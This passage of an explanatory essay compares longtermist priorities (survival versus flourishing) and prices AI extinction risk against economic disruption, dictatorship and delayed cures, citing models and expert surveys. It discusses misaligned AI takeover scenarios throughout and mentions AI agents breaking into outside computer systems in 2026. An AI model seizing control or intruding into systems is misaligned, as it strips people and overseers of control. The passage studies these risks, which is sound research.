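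For the two to have equal priority, work on flourishing would have to be at least 1,000 times less tractable. MacAskill and Trammell argue that such large differences are rare. If doubling the effort on one problem solves 10% of it, doubling the effort on a problem ten times less tractable solves 1%. Solving 10% of the second problem then takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original effort. A problem 1,000 times less tractable would be practically hopeless, and they don't think flourishing is.

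The words "at least" make their conclusion consistent with the numbers, but its modesty doesn't come from the calculation. MacAskill says that tractability is the strongest argument against his view and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing ranks higher. That caution is sensible, because the scale estimate depends on a disputed theory of value and the estimates of tractability and neglectedness are rough guesses, as MacAskill and Trammell admit about the latter. Still, the model supports "same ballpark" only for someone who trusts its inputs so little that a result of 100 might really be 1.

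Two comparisons give some support to the guess about neglectedness, though both concern power concentration, which is only one part of flourishing. MacAskill estimated in 2026 that longtermists and people in AI safety devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to AI-enabled power concentration. The 80,000 Hours headcounts for alignment and power concentration give a ratio within that range.

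Survival could also attract much more effort in future, because most people don't want to die and nobody has a comparable desire to make good use of other solar systems. US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans would be worth more than $1 trillion. Tremlett doubted this calculation, since agencies developed the figure for choosing between ordinary safety measures and it may be a poor guide to what people would pay to prevent extinction. The broader point is plausible even without the calculation.

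The same point makes flourishing less tractable. People who want to avoid death only have to learn about the danger, but people who don't care about distant galaxies would have to start caring about them. A single company can invest in alignment research, and a single foundation can pay for masks or lamps that kill germs in the air, but rights for digital minds and rules for space usually require laws, and often treaties. Some people would also lose out under the best policy and would fight it.

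Lack of time may be the biggest obstacle to work on flourishing. AI safety took many years to become a field with organisations that could use money and staff well. MacAskill and Trammell think work on the most neglected parts of flourishing looks comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away. They are optimistic because work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, and research and new organisations changed that. This precedent is less reassuring given the faster progress METR measured in 2026, because a new field may not have another decade.

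### Which worlds need saving

MacAskill and Trammell also argue for flourishing on the grounds that a person who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in a badly run world, which is less likely to have a wonderful future.

In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and an F of 19%. The badly run world has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. Before anyone knows which world they live in, the risk is 20% and F averages 10%. Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe. Of every 20 catastrophes prevented, 19 would have struck the badly run world. The expected value of F therefore falls to 95% × 1% + 5% × 19% = 1.9%, so saving the world does only about a fifth as much good as it seemed to.

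The effect is real, but its size depends on why the world was in danger. If firms raced ahead carelessly and governments let them, the same failings might well spoil the future later. If alignment was a hard technical problem that even a wise society could have got wrong, the danger is much weaker evidence of how the survivors would behave. MacAskill and Trammell also describe an opposite effect. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI could become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also get more value out of each computer. They think this effect is weaker, but call the matter debatable.

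### Where misalignment and disruption fit

S and F don't correspond neatly to the danger from misaligned AI and the danger from obedient AI, respectively.

| Event | Where it counts |
|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no other intelligent species evolves | S |
| Misaligned AI takes over and builds a worthless civilisation | S |
| Misaligned AI takes over, but its civilisation has some value | F |
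| A human dictatorship lasts for ever and wastes most of the future | Mostly F |
| People keep control but never give digital minds the rights they should have | F |
| Unemployment reaches 10% for a few years, then falls | Neither |
| Unemployment leads voters to elect a ruler who cannot be removed | Mostly F |

A future counts as survival if it is worth more than 0.1% of the best feasible one. MacAskill (2025) concedes in a footnote to *Better Futures* that this threshold puts some AI takeovers and human coups under S and others under F, which can be unintuitive. He considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that line blurry too.

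A permanent dictatorship worth 2% of the best future would therefore lower F, even though most researchers would call it an existential catastrophe. So a longtermist who finds flourishing more important may still be focused on existential risk. Many of the lock-ins that obedient AI could cause are existential risks that lower F, and they are probably the clearest longtermist reason to act on the second argument for AI safety.

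The model gives very little support for prioritising ordinary disruption. A lost job, a fall in wages or a misleading political campaign harms people in the near term, and the derivation leaves out near-term value from the start. Such harms matter to a longtermist only if they have lasting effects.

### Whether anything except extinction lasts

The whole case for F assumes that people can improve the far future in ways that last. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts this because the effects of most human actions disappear, often within years and almost always within millennia. Preventing extinction is an exception. If humanity would otherwise have died out in the next decade, preventing that continues to matter for as long as people exist.

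Even very durable institutions look fragile on this timescale. If a constitution lost only 1% of its remaining influence each century, about 37% would be left after 10,000 years and about 0.004% after 100,000. An improvement is therefore useful to a longtermist only if its influence stops decaying altogether, or if it helps shape something else whose influence does.

MacAskill and Assadi accept this and argue that permanent arrangements are reasonably likely this century. An AI workforce that can be copied endlessly could keep a dictator in power or enforce a constitution, and groups that settled different star systems might hold them for ever. Earlier events could matter by affecting who is in charge when those arrangements are made. A dictator who keeps power for ten years might develop the means to keep it for another 20, and if advanced AI arrives within that time, the regime could last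 for ever instead of ending when the dictator dies.

Hutchinson acknowledges that AI could make rulers immortal, but adds that new technology has often overturned the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a great deal of new technology. She similarly doubts that the first space settlers would permanently determine who owns which stars, because later, faster spacecraft could overtake theirs.

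Her objection could change the ranking even if it is only partly right. In the worked example, an extra point of F is worth eight extra points of S if both last. If the gain in F has only a one-in-eight chance of lasting, a point of each is worth the same. When people solve equal shares of each problem, the ratio is 36, so the gain in F needs only a one-in-36 chance of lasting, or about 3%, to match the gain in S. Someone who thinks lasting improvements are rare but possible could therefore still favour flourishing. Someone who thinks they happen once in a thousand attempts should not, unless neglectedness makes up the difference. A low estimate of tractability may already include the chance that the gain won't last, so that doubt should not be counted twice.

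Gains in survival may not last either. Replying to Hutchinson, Ben Millwood pointed out that saving humanity this decade has an enormous effect only if the risk of extinction later becomes very low and stays low. Otherwise it only delays extinction. People who expect the risk to fall usually appeal to space settlement, because a disaster on one planet would no longer reach everyone. But if settlement protects the human species, it may also protect its ideas and institutions. Hutchinson had partly anticipated this point, as she suspected that she was treating a modest chance of lasting political change as zero and the chance of lasting survival as certain.

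### When AI replaces humanity

In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill questions whether AI threatens extinction in the sense her argument requires. He expects humans to survive as a species in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, which fits Greenblatt's estimates of how many people would die. More importantly, he thinks the AI would settle space in essentially all cases of disempowerment. On this view, there will be a long future whether humans or AI prevail, and AI safety affects who guides it.

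He gives a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He gives a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, though he lowers that somewhat for events whose effects anyone could predict. A year earlier, in Tremlett's symposium, he gave a 1–5% chance of a point of no return this century, after which all intelligent life from Earth would eventually disappear. The under 1% and 1–5% figures are personal guesses, and the difference between them roughly indicates how uncertain they are.

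These numbers are low partly because another species might replace humans. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that some other animal would develop a civilisation if people died out, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen was less hopeful in the symposium, because he thought technological culture like ours might be an evolutionary accident that is unlikely to happen again. In that case, an engineered pandemic would perhaps be the main way intelligent life on Earth could end. Such a pandemic would have little to do with misalignment, though AI could help somebody make the pathogen.

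MacAskill's reply greatly weakens the argument that misalignment deserves priority because extinction is uniquely permanent, but it weakens the case for preventing AI takeover much less. A machine civilisation could spread across the galaxy and still be worth almost nothing, for example if none of the machines could feel anything. In his model, that outcome counts as a failure to survive.

The reply also puts AI takeover and human dictatorship on a more equal footing, because misaligned AI systems could keep control forever by the same methods as a dictator with obedient AI. Anyone who thinks an AI regime would last therefore needs a reason specific to human rulers to think a dictatorship would not. Human rulers quarrel and change their minds, for example, but such reasons are much weaker than the general observation that history is full of failed attempts to control the future.

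The remaining question is how bad each regime would be. Hutchinson notes that human goals usually leave a use for other humans, while an AI's goals could be entirely alien. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free society's future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one, a permanent dictatorship's 4%, and a misaligned AI's nothing. Preventing an AI takeover then gains 10 points, while preventing a dictatorship gains 6. A fairly small difference in probability or neglectedness could make preventing the dictatorship the better priority. If the dictatorship's future would instead be worth 9%, preventing the AI takeover does ten times as much good, and the dictatorship would have to be much more likely or much more neglected to deserve equal priority.

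### Thorstad's doubt about astronomical value

Reducing any existential risk may be worth far less than longtermists suppose. David Thorstad develops this criticism in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which MacAskill cites. The criticism concerns the probability of surviving later centuries, the middle term that the S × F model leaves out.

A short calculation shows the problem. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that each century carries the same risk *r* of ending everything. The expected value of the future is:

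v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% in every century, the future is worth 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to 5*v*. The gain is one extra century, which is a great deal but not astronomical. If the risk is 1% in every century, eliminating this century's risk raises the value of the future from 99*v* to 100*v*, which is the same gain. A higher constant risk therefore doesn't make safety work more valuable, because whoever survives this century must face the same risk in the next.

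Eliminating this century's risk adds far more value if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later century. The future is then worth about 800,000*v*, and eliminating this century's risk adds about 200,000*v*. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the idea that humanity is passing through a temporary period of high risk. Mogensen agreed in the symposium that the case for longtermism arguably depends heavily on this hypothesis.

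Advanced AI offers some reason to accept the hypothesis. Aligned systems might defend against pandemics and prevent wars, and settlements in other star systems would be hard to destroy all at once. But these are predictions about technology nobody has built. The risk would also have to fall by several orders of magnitude, far more than a fall from 20% to 2% per century, and stay low for a very long time.

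Thorstad's argument does little to decide between survival and flourishing. If risk is a constant 20% per century and F is 10%, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.05*v*. Raising F by one percentage point makes every surviving century a tenth better, which raises the value of the future to 4.4*v*. That gain is eight times as large, the same ratio as before. Higher risk in later centuries reduces both gains by the same proportion, as long as the improvement to F lasts as long as civilisation does. It also makes that condition easier to meet, because the improvement needs to last only a few centuries instead of billions of years.

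Thorstad's argument matters more for ordinary disruption, because if the future is worth a few centuries rather than millions of them, harms to people in this century are no longer negligible by comparison. A longtermist who accepted the argument would have to weigh unemployment and bad government in their own right, not only as possible causes of lock-in.

### The 2025 debate

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people looking for the most effective ways to do good, held a week-long debate on this choice. Users voted on whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" than by raising the value of futures in which "we" survive. They could vote anywhere from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

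Of the 80 or so people whose votes appeared beside their comments, nearly two-thirds leaned towards better futures, and most of the rest preferred preventing extinction. People who comment may differ from those who only vote, so these figures are a rough guide to opinion even on that site.

In the comments, people on the same side gave very different reasons. Derek Shiller, 93% of the way towards disagreement, argued that everyone has a reason to fear extinction, while few people work on decisions that could lock in a path for humanity. Several others expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness, often because of factory farming, and saw little point in prolonging it. Geoffrey Miller agreed completely with the statement. He trusted his grandchildren to solve their own problems but doubted that his own generation would make sure they were alive to do it. Others agreed mainly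 because they could see practical ways to prevent extinction but few to improve the far future.

The organisers' definition of "our" as all intelligent life from Earth also caused confusion. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that could count as survival, in which case preventing it would count as making the future better. Tremlett tried to clarify that machines without consciousness or moral value shouldn't count as survivors, but by then people had been voting on different questions.

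The definition explains much of the spread in the symposium's estimates. Moorhouse thought the chance of extinction this century, as the organisers defined it, was much less than 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90%. Colbourn was far more pessimistic about AI, and he also doubted that machines that replaced humanity would count as life or matter morally.

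MacAskill suggested separating four aims: making sure there is a future at all, making human control of the future more likely, improving futures under human control, and improving futures under AI control. Most alignment research serves the second aim, but in the vote it could count as work on better futures, as could efforts to prevent dictatorship. Owen Cotton-Barratt placed himself 86% of the way towards disagreement, apparently one of the firmer votes against prioritising extinction, and commented that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention.

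## Weighing the two when only people alive now count

Human extinction would kill about eight billion people alive today, which is reason enough to spend heavily on preventing it, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. But leaving out the far future, which holds nearly all the value in the S × F model, changes how misaligned and obedient AI compare. For people alive now, a dictatorship that lasts forever is hardly worse than one that lasts for the rest of their lives.

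### The price of a small risk

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. Suppose a safer road junction would spare each of 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and each of them would pay $100 for it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It does not mean that anyone would sell their life for $10 million, only that people trade money against small risks at roughly this rate. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

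At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 to each American. Across about 340 million Americans, that is $3.4 trillion, or roughly 12% of a year's national income. This total excludes people in other countries, who would get the same protection.

The method works only for small risks. It would value removing a 50% risk of death at $5 million per person, and hardly anyone could pay that much.

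Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should do much more about AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

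1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, this risk is about 1.85% per decade. The catastrophes in question would each kill at least five billion people out of a population of up to nine billion, so each person's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1% per decade. That is around ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

AI accounts for about 0.6% per decade, more than half of the total. But Ord's 10% is an estimate of existential catastrophe, and people could survive some kinds of AI takeover. The assumption that five-ninths of humanity would die is close to Greenblatt's guess of about half, but there is little evidence for either number. Shulman and Thornley note that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away, which would make the risk in this decade lower than average. That qualification is weaker now, given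 how fast AI advanced in 2026.

They object to making the same case on longtermist grounds for two reasons. First, many people do not believe that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, policy based on that belief would have to impose extreme costs on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Cost-benefit analysis limits spending, because a government pays for a measure only while the benefits to the people paying exceed their costs.

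Shulman and Thornley think such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The main projects it would leave out are those like refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these do little for most people alive now. They suggest that longtermists try to convince the public that such projects are worth paying for, and that governments fund them as far as people become willing to pay.

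### How much to spend on safety

Jones turns the same reasoning into a model. A typical person can spend part of their income on reducing a one-off risk of extinction, and consumes the rest. The best share to spend, *s*, satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With deliberately cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, it would be worth spending 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of national income.

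In the full model, the best policy is to spend much more, 15.8% of national income every year for a decade. The baseline assumes a 1% risk over those ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's income would achieve half of that maximum reduction.

Most of the gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from the assumed effectiveness of spending, η, which is about 0.28 at the baseline optimum instead of 0.01. Nobody has measured η, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, still giving no weight to future generations. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For example, if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be best to spend nothing.

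These numbers could be far off and present spending would still look inadequate. One per cent of American income is about $290 billion a year. Even a hundredth of that would be nearly three times the $1 billion that 80,000 Hours estimates the world spends on alignment and control. But a field with about 1,000 researchers could not spend $290 billion well next year, so the model is better evidence that spending should grow than of how large it should eventually be.

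### How much risk faster growth is worth

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by *g* but brings a probability δ of killing everyone. People should carry on until:

value of a year of life = g ÷ δ

The left-hand side, again measured in years of consumption, is about 6 for an average American, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the paper puts annual consumption at about $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% annual risk, the right-hand side is 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

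How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of life then rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years. Their consumption grows 55-fold, and they run a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit falls fast enough that welfare has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner. With a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2 (logarithmic utility corresponds to 1), they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption.

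The result is also very sensitive to the level of risk. At a 2% annual risk, g ÷ δ is 5, which is less than 6, so nobody should use the AI. Jones describes both risk levels as made up. The model also overstates the case for using AI because it assumes that the economy wouldn't grow without AI and that waiting wouldn't make AI safer. Tom Houlden relaxed both assumptions in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model, and found that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk.

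Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They think very fast growth requires AI to take over decisions from slow humans, which could kill everyone at once if the AI is misaligned. The largest risk worth accepting is:

tolerable risk = 1 − (welfare without an AI takeover ÷ welfare under a perfectly aligned AI)

They assume growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover. If growth is 30% a year under aligned AI and future welfare is discounted by 3% a year, the tolerable risk is 45% with logarithmic utility. The tolerable risk falls to about 1 in 100,000 with a risk aversion of 2, which they consider realistic.

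The second figure is much too low because of where they set the zero point for welfare. Their results match a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With a risk aversion of 2, people at that starting level already have 99.998% of the greatest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing to it. That starting level also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Replacing 47,000 with 6 and keeping their other assumptions gives a tolerable risk of about 8%.

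That is still a cautious estimate. Carlsmith later put the risk above 10%, even allowing for the chance that nobody would build such AI before 2070.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety. Even with logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Such a large sacrifice is more plausible because consumption grows by 30% a year, so people would return to their starting standard of living in about seven years.

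### Death compared with lost income

These models all follow one typical person who shares in the growth, so nobody in them loses a job to AI. Comparing extinction with disruption therefore requires another calculation. The one below is only an illustration. It assumes logarithmic utility and does not discount later years.

Suppose a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, and people have 40 years left on average. Death then costs 5 × 40 = 200 units. If AI cuts everyone's income by 20% for 20 years, and people consume what they earn, each person loses:

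−ln(0.8) × 20 ≈ 0.223 × 20 ≈ 4.5 units

A 1% chance of everyone dying is an expected loss of 2 units. That is about as bad as a 45% chance of everyone losing a fifth of their income for 20 years, which would be a loss of 4.5 units (0.45 × 4.5 ≈ 2). If that income loss were certain, it would be as bad as a 2.2% chance of extinction.

| Disruption | Cost per person | Chance of it that is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction |
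|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 20% of income for 20 years | 4.5 units | 45% |
| A quarter of people lose 80% for 20 years | 8.0 | 25% |
| Everyone loses 20% for 20 years, and 1% of people die | 6.4 | 31% |
| Everyone loses 20% for life | 8.9 | 22% |
| Everyone loses 20% for life, and 1% of people die | 10.8 | 18% |
| Everyone loses 50% for life | 27.7 | 7% |

The first two rows have the same total loss if everyone starts with the same income, but the loss in the second does nearly twice as much harm, because one person losing most of their income is much worse than several people each losing a little. This matters because AI is more likely to put some people out of work than to cut every wage equally. If a disruption also led to a war or a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity, those deaths would do almost half as much harm as 20 years of lost income.

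Which danger ranks higher depends on the estimate of extinction risk used. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply a 0.6% risk of death from AI per decade, which is as bad as roughly a one in four chance of the income loss in the first row. Carlsmith's and Greenblatt's estimates together imply a 2.7% risk by 2070. If that risk fell on people today, the loss would be 5.4 units, which is worse than a certainty of the income loss. Someone who expects AI to raise most people's incomes, even if it lowers some wages, will give disruption even less weight.

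However, income is a poor measure of the worst things obedient AI could do. Suppose living under a dictatorship makes each year of life worth a fifth less. A person then loses one unit a year, or 40 units over the rest of their life, so a 1% chance of extinction would be only as bad as a 5% chance of such a dictatorship. Anyone who thinks AI-enabled coups are at least five times as likely as extinction could therefore prioritise preventing them without giving any weight to the far future.

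Likewise, a misaligned AI that takes control but leaves people alive would be about as bad for people living now as a human dictator who treated them the same way. So the case for putting misalignment first depends on how many people a takeover would kill, which was a secondary question for longtermists.

### The cost of delay

People alive now could also lose a great deal if AI comes too slowly. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might find cures for many of the diseases that kill them.

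In a second model by Jones, people face the risk of extinction only once. With a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10% a year, it is worth accepting an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If cures from AI also halve the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life stay valuable to someone who is already rich, while extra consumption is worth less and less.

Growiec and Prettner discuss cures only briefly. They accept that AI would be more attractive if it reduced other dangers, but reply that it might equally increase them, and that misaligned AI is a much greater threat to the species than asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war. Their reply does not cover ordinary illness, which eventually kills most people but does not threaten the species.

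Nick Bostrom develops this point the most. His 2014 book already argued that concern for existing people favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of one of its chapters. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying during it but will die of the disease.

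In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

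Few people would accept a 97% risk of death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom recognises that most would refuse even a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The case for speed is also strongest when the only alternative is never building superintelligence, but people can instead wait while researchers make it safer.

His next model allows for waiting. In one case, launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, so a year's delay lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die each year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life. Averaged over everyone, that is also a loss of two percentage points. The two effects nearly balance, so the best wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is eight months.

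The death rate in that calculation is too high for the near term. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. With that rate, the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, concern for existing people supports a much longer delay than the published figure.

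Bostrom then supposes that safety research will speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In that case, it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and launching it immediately would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. The best pause is 1.3 years, after which the risk would still be about 10%.

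Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. That reading is fair about development, since in many of the paper's scenarios people do best by reaching superintelligence sooner than they otherwise would. It is less fair about deployment, where a short pause usually helps. Bostrom says the results do not by themselves justify any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work.

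He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than no pause. It might come too early to be useful, or move the research to secret military projects. Chips could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. People would also want different timing, because those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain and less to lose from speed, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer system.

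Delaying AI by a year would deprive at most about 0.76% of people alive now of the chance to live longer, no matter how much AI could extend their lives. If the delay lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.76 percentage points, it therefore saves more lives than it loses. The threshold is somewhat higher if AI would also have made that year much better for everyone else.

Delaying AI to protect people's incomes is harder to justify. Suppose AI medicine would have given 20 more years of life to everyone who dies during a one-year delay. In the units used above, the average loss from the delay is 0.0076 × 20 × 5 = 0.76 per person, so the delay would have to prevent about a sixth of the 20-year income loss to be worthwhile. If medicine would have given them 1,400 more years, the average loss is 53 units, more than any income loss in the table. Income support, retraining, and safety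 research done alongside AI development would protect workers without delaying cures.

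## How researchers rank the dangers, and why the ranking has moved

The comparisons in the last two sections depend on probabilities that nobody can measure, so several teams have asked experts to estimate them. The estimates vary with which experts are asked and how bad an outcome must be to count.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared 24 kinds of harm from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

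For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

| Risk | People claiming expertise | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
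|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 17% | 7% |

Inequality and unemployment, on which 66 people claimed expertise, also started above 10% and was still at 11% with safeguards.

Power centralisation and misalignment are effectively tied, since they are only one point apart and the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation without safeguards runs from 12% to 25%. Safeguards cut the figure for misalignment by nearly half and the figure for power centralisation by about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately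 left the safeguards vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Misalignment had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information (17% compared with 13%), but false information was among the five worst risks by average severity and misalignment was not. The experts on misalignment must therefore also have put more weight on mild outcomes. Someone who cares mainly about worst cases should rank misalignment higher than its average severity suggests.

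A "catastrophic" outcome here can be far smaller than extinction. More than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) would qualify, and so would $100 billion of financial loss, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. But the threshold for harms to democracy was "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which is close to an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be more comparable to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert on power centralisation could have had either a large financial loss or a permanent dictatorship in mind, and we can't tell which from the 18% figure.

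The categories don't match the two arguments for AI safety very closely either. "Dangerous capabilities" includes mass harm by misaligned systems, so part of the takeover risk belongs there. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as seizures of power. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding the risks together, because they overlap and may interact. Adding the five risks with the highest average severity would give a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2030, far more than the experts' answers support.

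All 272 experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and power centralisation second, with 24%. Misalignment was not in the top five. An advantage of this question is that the same people considered every risk, though many were judging subjects outside their expertise.

The experts specialised in AI risk, and many were volunteers, so they may be more worried than other AI experts. They also answered before AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, and those break-ins might have changed their view of misalignment. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much extra effort would achieve, so their results rank the dangers but don't show where another researcher would help most.

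### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much stricter definition of catastrophe. It reports a standing panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters earned that title through their accuracy in forecasting tournaments about world politics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

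Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period under two scenarios. In the first, AI remains a capable assistant. In the second, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
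| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which is also the main disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares.

Combining these answers into a single estimate requires the probability of rapid progress, which the panel has not quite given. In 2025, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would eventually say that AI in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If we nevertheless treat 23% as the probability of rapid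 progress, and assume progress is otherwise slow, the risk by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%. After the progress of 2026, 50% may be a more reasonable guess, which would raise the risk to 6%.

The question also covers only part of each argument. It includes a misaligned AI killing a billion people and a terrorist using an obedient AI to do the same, but excludes an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive and a bloodless dictatorship.

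A separate question about democracy is more relevant to the second argument. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that rates governments, classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be classed as authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

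On these numbers, democratic decline in two large countries is five times as likely as an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity (25% by 2040, compared with 5% by 2050). Whether it is a bigger danger to people alive now depends on which countries decline. In the units from the previous section, a death counts as a loss of 200 and a lifetime under dictatorship as a loss of 40. A 5% chance that a tenth of humanity dies is then an average loss of 1 unit per person worldwide. A 25% chance of lifelong dictatorship in two countries is an average loss of about 2.2 units if they are the United States and India, and about 0.2 if they are Britain and Italy. The loss would be smaller if the countries recovered, as many have. The forecast covers only how a country is classed in 2040, not whether its people could still vote its rulers out later.

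### The safety leaders' survey

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field and in AI safety, surveyed the attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

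The question didn't mention AI or distinguish misalignment from human power grabs, and respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, adding that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

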